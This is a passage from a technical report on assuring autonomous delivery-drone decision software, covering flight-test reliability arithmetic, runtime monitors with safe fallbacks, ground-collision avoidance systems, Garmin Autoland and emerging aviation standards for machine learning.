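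Simulation was useful early on. It exposed a logic error that stopped the drone from reversing the commands, and it showed the drone drifting off course, which strengthened the case for navigating by landmarks. But the simulated tunnel walls had no collision detection, so tests could not detect crashes into them. The simulation also left out draughts and the gradual drift of motion sensors, and repeated runs of the same test gave different results. The tools came with no quality assurance. Physical tests did not make up for these limits because the team's test space lacked the mine's harsh conditions. Ryan and colleagues concluded that such simulations may provide only limited assurance for a mature design.

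In *Towards a Methodology to Test UAVs in Hazardous Environments*, Page, Fisher and colleagues suggest a sensible way to divide up the checks on a drone that inspects oil rigs. Formal methods check whether the software made a safe decision, simulation checks whether the decision led to safe actions, and physical tests check how well both match reality. Their simulations would vary conditions such as wind speed and direction to find the limits within which the drone can operate safely, as navies do for helicopters that land on ships. A few real flights near those limits would then show whether they are right. A simulated driveway would be harder to check this way, because the ways a driveway can look can't be put on a scale as wind speed and direction can.

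### Flight hours without a failure

Flight records avoid the problem of realism, and engineers can draw conclusions from them without listing situations first. The reasoning behind Weiser's 3,000 gust simulations also works for flight hours. With a constant failure rate $\lambda$, the chance of no failure in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the hours needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$:

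$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 1,000 drones flying continuously |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342 years |

Whether flight testing is enough therefore depends on the target failure rate. A large delivery company could demonstrate a rate of $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, but nobody could demonstrate the $10^{-9}$ that applies to catastrophic failures on airliners.

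The company would also want a drone that is better than the target. If the true failure rate is $10^{-6}$, the fleet has a 74% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure, but at $5\times10^{-6}$, which still meets the target of $10^{-5}$, the chance is 22%. One failure during the test raises the required test time to about 474,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculated that a test of 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. They noted that costs rarely allow more than ten copies.

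One way to shorten the test is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

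The second way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. This helps if the software receives few inputs, but not for flight control, which receives ten or more a second. For software that receives one input an hour and takes a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculated about 32 years of testing, which a thousand computers could now do in 12 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that real systems would benefit, because slower systems usually need longer to process each input, and someone still has to determine whether each answer is correct.

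A decision layer is closer to the slow system. Suppose the delivery drone makes one landing choice per flight hour and a full simulation of it takes five minutes. Ruling out a rate of $10^{-5}$ would take 300,000 simulations, or about a day on 1,000 computers. Computing time would matter much less than whether the simulated driveways were realistic and whether a program could recognise a bad choice.

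### Combining flight hours with confidence in the software

Airliners carry software that nobody has tested for billions of hours. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* explains why that can be reasonable. If the only evidence is 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 failure-free hours is about 50%, and the chance of a billion is negligible. The rest of the confidence has to come from examining how engineers developed the software, which may justify believing that it has no faults.

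Let $p_0$ be the probability that the software is fault-free, and let $q$ be its chance of failing in any hour if it is faulty. The probability of surviving $n$ hours is

$$P_{\text{survive}}(n)=p_0+(1-p_0)(1-q)^n.$$

Only the second term shrinks as the hours add up. If scrutiny justifies a $p_0$ of 0.9, the software has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it flies.

A 90% probability that the software is fault-free is not good enough by itself, because about one in ten aircraft types would have faulty software. Flying without failures raises that probability. If faulty software would fail at $10^{-5}$ per hour, 300,000 failure-free hours raise it from 90% to 99.4%. If faulty software would fail at only $10^{-7}$ per hour, the same number of hours raises it to just 90.3%.

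Nobody knows $q$ in practice, so researchers at City University in London worked out the worst case. Rushby reports that if $p_0$ is above 0.9, the second term stays well above zero as long as the hours already flown without failure exceed a tenth of the total. By that ratio, supporting a billion hours from testing alone would take 100 million hours of tests. But flight tests need to support only the first six months or so, because a new aircraft type starts with only a few aircraft. The hours flown in those months then support the next period, when more aircraft are flying. In principle, a record of 100,000 hours could support a total of a million, and a million could support ten million.

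This is a good answer to Butler and Finelli for software that engineers can scrutinise. An explicit decision program has readable rules, and a proof about them could help justify a high $p_0$. However, "fault-free" means only that the program meets its requirements, which may be poor.

The formula is less helpful for a learned component. Rushby points out that machine learning offers only training data in place of the requirements and visible design that normally justify $p_0$. More basically, a detector known to miss one vehicle in a thousand certainly has faults, so $p_0$ is zero and only the shrinking term remains. Rushby allows for software whose remaining faults are extremely unlikely to cause a failure, but one miss in a thousand is much too frequent for that.

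### Flight tests for small drones in the United States

For small, low-risk drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on flying the whole aircraft. Its durability and reliability approach has manufacturers demonstrate safety mainly through a long series of test flights. For example, the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5, a 17-kilogram delivery drone, require test flights across the full range of distances, weights, winds and weather in which the drone will operate, including the worst combinations, with as many drones per pilot as the company wants to fly. No test flight may end in a loss of control, a collision, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery area.

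The number of hours the FAA requires depends on the intended operation, with fewer for farm work in the countryside than for package delivery in a city. The FAA first proposed basing the tests on population density, but dropped the idea because density can be misleading. For instance, a drone may cross a city along an empty greenway, or fly over an industrial area where few people live but many work.

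Some commenters wanted the FAA to require the software standard used for crewed aircraft, and Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, suggested a structured development process for critical software. The FAA declined both, reasoning that the test flights test the system as a whole. Manufacturers still have to test any software that could affect safety and track changes to it.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) calls for at least three aircraft, whose hardware and software stay fixed throughout. Most extreme conditions, such as the highest temperature, need at least three flights. The team also deliberately causes failures, such as a stopped motor or a lost satellite signal, at least once each. Three successful flights in one condition are weak evidence by themselves, since a drone that failed half the time in that condition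 would still pass one time in eight.

Matternet (2022) announced that its M2 delivery drone had become the first non-military uncrewed aircraft to receive an FAA type certificate, which approves a design. AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reports that the evaluation took four years, during which the M2 and several other models made commercial flights under an exemption. *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, by the company's law firm, Hogan Lovells, refers to thousands of test flights. If there were 5,000 flights of 15 minutes each, with no failures, they would rule out failure rates above about one in 420 hours. The FAA (2022) published similar criteria that the Wingcopter 198 US would have to meet for approval.

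Like the risk ratio for collision avoidance, this approach judges decisions by their results. A collision counts as a failure whether a motor or a bad decision caused it. But the drone above the parked van would also fail the test if it landed in an empty field outside its recovery area, even if that was the safest choice. An industry group argued that a landing in a safe place should not invalidate a test, and the FAA disagreed.

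The tests may also leave out important decisions. Manufacturers have to demonstrate automatic avoidance of aircraft and obstacles only if they want that feature approved. They must always show that the pilot can reroute the drone or end the flight, so approval still relies on the pilot to make some of the decisions.

### When past flights stop being good evidence

The arithmetic of failure-free hours holds only if future flights resemble past ones. A software update can make them differ, as Amazon's two crashes in Oregon suggest. Suppose 1,000 drones each fly four hours a day and receive new software every month. Each version would be flown for about 120,000 hours, enough to rule out a failure rate of $2.5\times10^{-5}$ per hour but not $10^{-5}$. The company could carry over hours from earlier versions by arguing that a change did not affect the landing software. That argument is hard to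 make for a retrained network, because training may have altered every parameter. In its comments to the FAA, EASA noted that long flight tests limit changes to the design.

Moving a fleet to a new place also changes its failure rate, as in the earlier example of white vans on snow. If a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a failure, 10,000 of them in snow, its record rules out failure rates above $10^{-5}$ per hour for that mix of weather, but only rates above $3\times10^{-4}$ per hour for snow. Even the snow figure assumes that snow in the new place is similar to the snow the fleet has already flown in.

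Flights also need to be reasonably independent. Two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona nine minutes apart, and a hundred drones on that route would have shared the same danger. In the extreme case, where groups of 100 drones always succeed or fail together, 300,000 flight hours count as only 3,000 and rule out a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ per hour instead of $10^{-5}$. Engineers cannot tell from a record with no failures how strongly the flights depend on one another, so they have to judge that from the routes, the weather and the shared software.

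A dangerous situation that arises once in a million hours has a 74% chance of not occurring in 300,000 hours of flying. Missing it is less of a problem than it first appears, because it can cause at most one failure per million hours, well within a target of $10^{-5}$ per hour. The limit that flight hours place on the failure rate also covers all such situations together, including ones nobody has imagined, which situation coverage cannot do.

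The limit, however, counts every failure equally, whether the drone comes down in a field or a playground. It also does not cover situations that are rare in testing but common in service. For example, a company that keeps children away from its test site will record no accidents involving children, no matter how many hours it flies there.

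## Limiting the software with a monitor and a fallback

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks the less trusted decision layer during flight and switches to a safe fallback before the drone gets into danger. If the monitor and the fallback always work in time, the decision layer can be a neural network, a language model or even poorly written code, and nobody has to show through proofs, tests or flight hours that it makes good decisions.

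A monitor and a fallback can greatly reduce the flight testing needed to demonstrate a low accident rate. Suppose the decision layer makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to deal with one in 10,000 of those mistakes. The decision layer's mistakes then cause an accident once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate by flying alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, but demonstrating the decision layer's own rate takes only 3,000. The rest of the evidence concerns the monitor and the fallback, which may be simple enough for ordinary proofs and tests. As with spare parts, multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor does not tend to fail in the same situations as the software it checks.

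### The Simplex arrangement

The usual design is called Simplex. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trace it in *GURU* to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. The design has four parts.

| Part | Job | For a drone near a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | runs the flight in normal conditions | the decision layer picks a route |
| Monitor | compares trusted measurements with a limit | works out whether the drone can still stop in time |
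| Switching rule | fixes the moment of takeover | switch when the remaining distance is only just enough |
| Verified fallback | keeps the aircraft safe | brake and hover |

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) stress in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the last three parts need a higher level of assurance than the function they guard. They see compelling evidence that the arrangement works well in aviation, but they have several doubts about using it with learned components.

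### When to take over at a boundary

Suppose a drone is flying straight at its geofence at speed $v$. The monitor and motors take $t$ seconds to react, and the drone then brakes at a rate $a$. The distance it needs is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the drone travels 7.5 m during the delay and 28.1 m while braking, or 35.6 m in total. If the position estimate can be wrong by up to 5 m, the monitor has to switch to the fallback when the estimated distance to the fence is 40.6 m. The 0.5-second delay must include both the wait until the monitor's next check and the time the motors take to respond.

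To see why this rule works, let $d$ be the true distance to the fence and define a reserve

$$r = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

which is the distance that would be left over if the drone started braking now. During braking, $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and so does the braking distance, so $\dot r = -v + v = 0$. Braking therefore uses up none of the reserve, and the delay uses at most $vt$, or 7.5 m. Because the monitor switches while at least 7.5 m of reserve remains, the reserve never becomes negative. That condition, $r \ge 0$, is the invariant, and it means the drone never crosses the fence. It holds for every route the decision layer could choose, including routes nobody has thought of.

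The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The drone doesn't speed up during the delay. If the decision layer could accelerate at 4 m/s² for that half-second, the drone would need 44.1 m instead of 35.6 m.
- It can always brake at 4 m/s². If a tailwind or a heavy parcel reduced this to 3 m/s², the drone could stop as much as 9.4 m beyond the fence.
- The position error stays within 5 m, and the fence is in the right place.
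- The monitor and the switch keep working when the decision layer crashes, for instance because they run on a separate computer.
- Hovering is safe.

Engineers can test most of these by flying the drone and measuring, without examining the software's decisions. However, the drone loses the use of some space. In a field 100 m wide, it could fly across at 15 m/s only in the middle 19 m, because it loses a 40.6 m strip on each side. At 5 m/s, each strip shrinks to 10.6 m.

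### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The F-16 fighter has flown with a system of this kind for years. The untrusted function is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn or concentrate too long on a target. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is close, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

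Air Force testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The same arithmetic as for flight hours rules out a failure rate above about one in 560 recoveries, if the tests were typical of service. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, and NASA credits it with saving 11 F-16 pilots. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, reports that the F-35 has had it since 2019. According to Aviation Week, the Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

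This is strong evidence for the principle, but in conditions that suit it. Mountains do not move, so a stored map stays accurate, and a fighter can usually climb to safety.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a version for light aircraft. The system continually predicts the paths of three escape manoeuvres: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It takes over only when the last usable path is about to come within 50 feet of the ground, which leaves the pilot in control for as long as possible.

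In simulations of 64,493 random situations over southern California, an autopilot deliberately flew a Cessna 172 towards the ground. The monitor switched control to the fallback 49,804 times, and this prevented a crash in 98.45% of those cases. Many of the 771 crashes happened at very low speed in steep mountains. The simulations left out starting positions in which the monitor would have switched immediately, so the figure does not cover an aircraft that is already in trouble when monitoring begins.

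Left turns were the least successful manoeuvre, with a protection rate of 96.61%, compared with 98.78% for right turns. Hook and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted path. In one left turn with a 30-knot wind, the error exceeded the accepted tolerance by 200 feet. The monitor needs an accurate model of the fallback to switch to it in time.

### The cost of false alarms

Hook and colleagues also fed the system tracking data from real Cessna 172 flights near Los Angeles, none of which had hit the ground. It would have taken over at least once in 34.05% of 8,241 flight segments, and about twice per flight hour. A few of these activations were justified, and some came from faulty tracking data, but most occurred around runways. The system already ignores alarms inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In one month's data, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819, and many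 of the remaining activations were just outside the rectangles.

A delivery drone would have this problem on every flight, because it deliberately descends towards the ground for each delivery. An operator could suppress the alarm above each customer's driveway, but the drone is likely to encounter vans and children there.

The requirements for the F-16's collision-avoidance system put avoiding false alarms ahead of avoiding missed ones. The system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the requirements are in this order because pilots switch off a system that constantly interrupts them, and then lose its protection.

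Nobody on board a drone can switch the monitor off, but an unnecessary fallback can injure people. Suppose the decision layer alone would injure someone once in a million flights, the monitor prevents 98% of those injuries, and each fallback landing has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring someone. If one flight in 100 ends in an unnecessary fallback landing, false alarms cause one injury per 10 million flights. That is five times as many injuries as the monitor fails to prevent, though the drone is still about eight times safer than it was without the monitor. If a third of flights ended in unnecessary fallback landings, false alarms would cause more than three injuries per million flights, and the drone would be safer without the monitor.

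### Monitors for neural networks

The fence monitor works for any decision layer. Other monitors check the answers of one particular network, and they can catch every wrong answer if engineers can list every input. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such monitors for simplified versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance tables. They trained networks to imitate the tables, compared the two at every grid point, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. In use, the software checks this list of exceptions, called the safety net, before it uses the network.

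The networks alone gave the right advice at 99.65% of grid points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones. Adding the list of exceptions raises both figures to 100%. A less accurate network would also reach 100% but would need a longer list.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. Real encounters usually fall between these points. The software rounds each encounter to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend neighbouring values. Software that fully agrees with the table also repeats any bad advice in it.

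The claimed memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare the two safety nets, which occupy 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, with a table that needs at least 4 GiB, but that table belongs to a larger system. The simplified versions have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points, so a plain list storing one byte of advice per point would take only about 2 and 35 MiB. Better encoding could shrink the larger safety net to an estimated 20 MiB. The full ACAS Xu would have more than 20,000 times as many points per network as the simplified horizontal version, and nobody has shown how large a safety net it would need.

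A landing-site detector can't have a safety net of this kind, because no table lists every possible image of a driveway with its right answer. A monitor can still check whether a network's answers fit known facts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues built one for a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, 2025).

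The software has the runway's real dimensions. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners the network located, then works out where the corners should appear from there. If the network's corners are too far from those points, given the uncertainty it outputs, the monitor rejects the answer. This check is possible because four corners provide eight coordinates, while position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the two extra coordinates can reveal an inconsistency.

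Valentin and colleagues trained the network on 10,093 images and checked it on 1,261 others, where its average error was less than a pixel. They then shifted the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's outputs. The monitor's measure of inconsistency clearly separated these faulty outputs from normal ones. The test was limited to one kind of artificial error and to images already cropped around the runway.

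The monitor also misses some errors. If all four corners shift together, they can look exactly like a correct view from a slightly different position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect the fault if the pixel errors are perfectly correlated.

### Above the parked van

For the delivery drone above the van, some limits are easy for a monitor to enforce and others are not.

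| Limit | What the monitor needs | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the boundary | position and speed | brake and hover |
| Stay above a minimum height on the way | height and rate of descent | stop descending |
| Keep enough charge for the backup site | battery level and wind | fly to the backup site |
| Do not land on an occupied site | a reliable view of the site | climb and hover |
| Do not wait when diverting is better | a definition of "better" | unclear |

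The first three depend on quantities that the drone can measure. The fourth depends on perception, and a monitor that uses the same camera as the decision layer adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose the main detector misses one vehicle in 1,000 and a second network misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one vehicle in 100,000. But if half of the main detector's misses come from glare or dirt on the shared lens that makes both networks fail, both miss about one in 2,000. The detector's own confidence would be an even weaker check because, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out, it shares every blind spot of the detector.

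Many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, according to Fenn and colleagues, so engineers would have to assure a second network to trust the first. A separate sensor helps, but the main system will normally have the best cameras and the most computing power, so a simpler monitor may wrongly overrule it.

It may be better to check something simpler than whether there is a van. A downward-facing laser could measure whether the surface is flat to within 20 cm. A van would fail that test even in darkness or glare, and the test needs no learned component. But it would also reject a driveway with a flowerpot on it, and it could miss a thin cable or accept an empty road. So an independent monitor can catch one important kind of perception error without establishing that the site is safe.

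The fallback is also a problem. A self-driving car can often pull over and stay parked for hours, but a hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs low. Braking at the fence therefore depends on the battery monitor, whose fallback is to fly to the backup site. That flight ends safely only if the site is clear.

With 30 seconds in reserve, the drone has to leave the van after four minutes of hovering. To have time to try a second backup site one minute beyond the first, it has to leave after three minutes. If each site is blocked 5% of the time, independently of the other, the second site reduces the chance of having nowhere to land from one in 20 to one in 400, but the van has one minute less to move. A company could get a more dependable fallback by fencing off a landing pad and watching it with a camera on the ground.

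### Conflicts and deadlines

Monitors can issue conflicting commands. If another aircraft approaches from above while someone is standing on the driveway below, a traffic monitor would command a descent that a landing-site monitor would forbid. In an Amazon test in February 2025, a drone detected another drone, descended and hit a cart.

The NASA software that Hook and colleagues tested is part of a larger system that always puts people first, then property, then the mission. This order settles whether to protect a bystander or a parcel, but not whether to protect a bystander or the pilot of the other aircraft. Fenn and colleagues warn that choosing between several monitors and fallbacks generally means deciding under uncertainty, which can be as hard to assure as the original software. Engineers can remove some conflicts beforehand, for example by placing every backup site inside the boundary.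 They also need a rule for returning control to the decision layer, because if it steers the drone straight back to the boundary, it could cause the rapid switching that destabilises even stable controllers.

The monitor must also finish its check before the drone has to act. Aerospace America describes runtime assurance as limited by time and computation, with seconds available for some planning decisions and milliseconds for perception. At 15 m/s, every extra tenth of a second the fence check takes adds 1.5 m to the distance required. A child running at 3 m/s from five metres away is under the drone in 1.7 seconds, so a one-second check leaves 0.7 seconds to stop the descent. Waiting for a second image to confirm the detection would reduce false alarms but use up more of that time.

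Some checks are less urgent. The decision to leave for the backup site develops over minutes, which is enough time to compare weather reports, battery readings and a message from a person on the ground.

### How much of the problem remains

Part of the assurance work moves to the monitor, which is also software and can have faults. NASA writes monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into ordinary program code. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the translated code behaves the same way as the original. It exposed several errors in Copilot, all since corrected. In one, the translated code gave the sign of zero as +1 instead of 0, so a monitor could treat an empty reserve as a positive one. The tool cannot prove that a monitor checks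 the right property, or that 5 m is a realistic limit for the position error.

Even so, assuring a small monitor should be much easier than assuring a large decision layer. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest level, to E. Fenn and colleagues describe a practice in which ordinary software can be developed to only level C if its monitor and fallback are developed to level A and the monitor can detect every failure in all operating conditions. They think it is unclear whether developers could reach even level C for a learned component, or whether a monitor could detect all of its failures.

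For boundaries, heights and battery reserves, a monitor removes most of the need to examine the software's decisions. For example, when the language models sent drones towards a point 50 kilometres away, the geofence stopped the drones regardless of how badly the models had misinterpreted the instruction.

The original problem remains within those limits, because a drone that landed beside a playing child might still pass every monitor's checks. A company can reduce the problem by delivering only to fenced pads with their own sensors, which can measure whether a pad is occupied. At an ordinary driveway, someone still has to show that the drone can recognise a safe place to land.

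## What aviation authorities accept as evidence

Aviation authorities have to approve or refuse aircraft while the research problems remain open, so their decisions test McAree's contrast in practice. In 2020, an authority used ordinary methods to approve software that chooses an airport and lands the aircraft there, so those methods can assure at least some decision-making software.

### How ordinary approval works

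Certification of crewed aircraft relies mainly on three documents. SAE's ARP4754 covers how engineers develop a whole system, ARP4761 covers how they assess its safety, and DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the American and European authorities both accept DO-178C as the way to show that software meets their rules.

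Engineers begin by listing what the aircraft does and how each function could fail. For example, a function that picks an airport in an emergency might pick none, or pick one whose runway is too short. The second failure is probably worse, because nobody would know to step in. The engineers grade each failure by its worst effect, use fault trees and similar methods to find which parts could cause it, and assign each part a matching level of rigour.

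| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | Code coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | none |

(Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives.) The objectives cover matters such as whether the detailed requirements follow from the general ones, whether the code matches them and whether tests exercise each one. At level A, someone other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

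All of this applies whether the software holds a tilt angle or picks an airport. If a team can write down the decision rules, it can build and check the software that follows them like any other program.

DO-178C covers verification but not validation, so software with the battery rule that lands a drone on a busy road could meet all 71 objectives. The people who validate the requirements under ARP4754 and assess hazards under ARP4761 have to find the mistake, and they also have to review any requirement that the programmers add. For instance, a programmer might write that the drone takes the first site on its list when two score equally. This seemingly harmless requirement could send every drone in a fleet to the same field.

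Ordinary approval gives good evidence that a handwritten decision program does what its programmers wrote, but weaker evidence that they wrote the right thing, because that evidence depends on which failures the assessors thought of.

### An approved system that chooses where to land

Garmin's Autoland takes over a light aircraft when the pilot cannot fly it. The FAA certified it in May 2020 as part of the Piper M600/SLS flight deck, so it gained approval under the existing system, as part of an aircraft type (Aviation Today, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Piper M600/SLS Aircraft*, 2020). EASA approved it the same year, and by mid-2024 more than 800 new aircraft had it (UK Civil Aviation Authority, *Garmin Emergency Autoland*, 2024).

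The system acts as a decision layer. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself, for instance after the pilot has been inactive for some time. It searches a stored database for aerodromes within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter, and ranks them by several factors. It then plans a route that stays clear of terrain, announces by radio what it will do, lands and brakes to a stop. The software is deterministic and has no learned component.

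This is the strongest counterexample to the view that assurance for control systems cannot carry over to decisions. However, the design achieves it by leaving a great deal out. The UK Civil Aviation Authority lists limits that would be alarming in a pilot:

- The system does not know about other aircraft and will not respond to collision avoidance advice.
- It will not break off a landing if something is blocking the runway.
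- It may choose a runway that the airport is not using at the time, and older software versions may choose one that is closed.
- It is unlikely to choose an aerodrome without air traffic services or a published satellite-guided approach.

The last of these makes the decision much easier. People have already surveyed every runway on the list, judged it suitable and designed a safe path down to it, so the software only has to pick one. The delivery drone above the parked van has no such list unless its operator restricts deliveries to prepared pads.

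The other limits are tolerable because Autoland is for emergencies, when the alternative is probably a crash. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and the chosen runway is blocked on one landing in 1,000. Autoland would land towards an obstacle about once in a billion flight hours. A delivery drone, however, lands on every trip. If it made three deliveries an hour without checking for vehicles, and one driveway in 50 had a vehicle in the landing spot, it would land on a vehicle about once every 17 hours.

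Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, the emergency systems engaged automatically, and the crew left them on. The software selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

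Autoland also sent air traffic control a message that the pilots were incapacitated, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) confirms that neither was. The message is part of a fixed script that Autoland sends whatever the reason for its activation. The error did no harm, but it led to false early reports about the crew. One landing is too little evidence to estimate how often the system would fail in service.

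Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, wants to extend ordinary certification to a whole flight. It is automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, from taxiing to landing, with a remote pilot supervising. The company announced in 2023 that the FAA had accepted its certification plan, which uses existing rules without special conditions or exemptions. Like Autoland, the design uses deterministic software without machine learning. Acceptance of the plan settles what evidence the company must produce, but it is far short of approval. The remote pilot also makes some of the decisions that the software would otherwise have to make, such as how to respond to a controller's unexpected request.

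### What machine learning does to the process

SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing standards were compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the difficulties, including that training data takes the place of detailed requirements, that nobody can trace a parameter to a written need, and that full code coverage is almost meaningless.

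Other problems appear only when engineers try to fit a learned component into an aircraft. Developers train a network on powerful computers, often with software that is unsuitable for flight, and then convert it to run on a much smaller onboard computer. The conversion can introduce small rounding differences that change the network's answers, so testing the original network is not enough. For example, if the original network gives "site clear" a score of 0.501 and the converted one gives it 0.499, a drone that requires at least 0.5 to land will refuse a site that the original network would have accepted.

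The network's statistical errors also have to fit into systems that expect definite facts, such as an agent's yes-or-no beliefs.

The committee is writing a new standard to fill these gaps, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a stage between the development of the whole system and the development of its ordinary software. In this stage, engineers specify what the learned component must do, collect and check its data, train it and test it. They then implement the trained model on the aircraft's computer and verify that it performs as well as it did before. The existing standards continue to apply around this stage.

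SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) sets out the planned scope of the standard's first issue, which covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It is limited to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers during training, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies only up to level C, so a developer cannot use it if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B.

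The standard does not cover levels above C, which excludes some obvious uses on drones. A detector whose failure could kill a bystander would normally need a higher level, unless another part of the system, such as a monitor with its own sensor, made that outcome much less likely. The standard also excludes reinforcement learning, so it does not apply to a network that has learned that way when to wait and when to divert. Nor does it cover handwritten decision programs, which remain under DO-178C.

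Publication of the standard has been delayed. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to address. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what reinforcement learning would require is due on 30 June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report a disagreement over the draft that publication may not settle. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, and would prefer to evaluate the finished model. It wants requirements for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This objection seems fair, because a careful process can still produce a poor network. But a measurement of the finished network is only as reliable as the set of images or situations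 used to make it, and checking that set means examining the process again.

### European proposals and levels of human involvement

EASA classifies AI by the role left to people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assistance to a person and Level 2 as cooperation, in which the software may act but a person oversees it. At Level 3, the software may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A camera network that shows a remote pilot the message "site occupied" would be at Level 1. A drone that uses AI to choose between waiting and diverting, with nobody watching, would be at Level 3.

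EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Because it stops at Level 2, it excludes unattended drones, whatever technique they use. Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI are to be covered later, so the proposal also excludes the language models that flew drones from English instructions.

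The proposal is also not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

EASA is exploring the missing cases in a concept paper. Proposed Issue 03, released in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper shows developers what EASA is likely to expect, but EASA does not approve any system by publishing it.

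*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the EASA document's opening chapters, explains that EASA separates symbolic AI from traditional programs whose rules are all written out and traceable. In symbolic AI, a reasoning engine draws conclusions from a store of knowledge. The rational agents that Dennis and colleagues verified could arguably fall into either category. People wrote all their plans by hand, as in ordinary software, but the agents also reason from beliefs. A developer would want to settle this early, because the category determines which kind of evidence to collect.

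The same summary describes a proposal to credit a system for the accidents it prevents, whereas conventional assessment considers only the harm it does when it fails. If AI demonstrably makes an operation safer overall, its required assurance level could fall by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This would help a system such as a learned version of Autoland, whose benefit is easy to see. A delivery company would find it harder to identify what its landing software is safer than, since many of its flights replace van journeys rather than riskier flights.

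### American case-by-case approval

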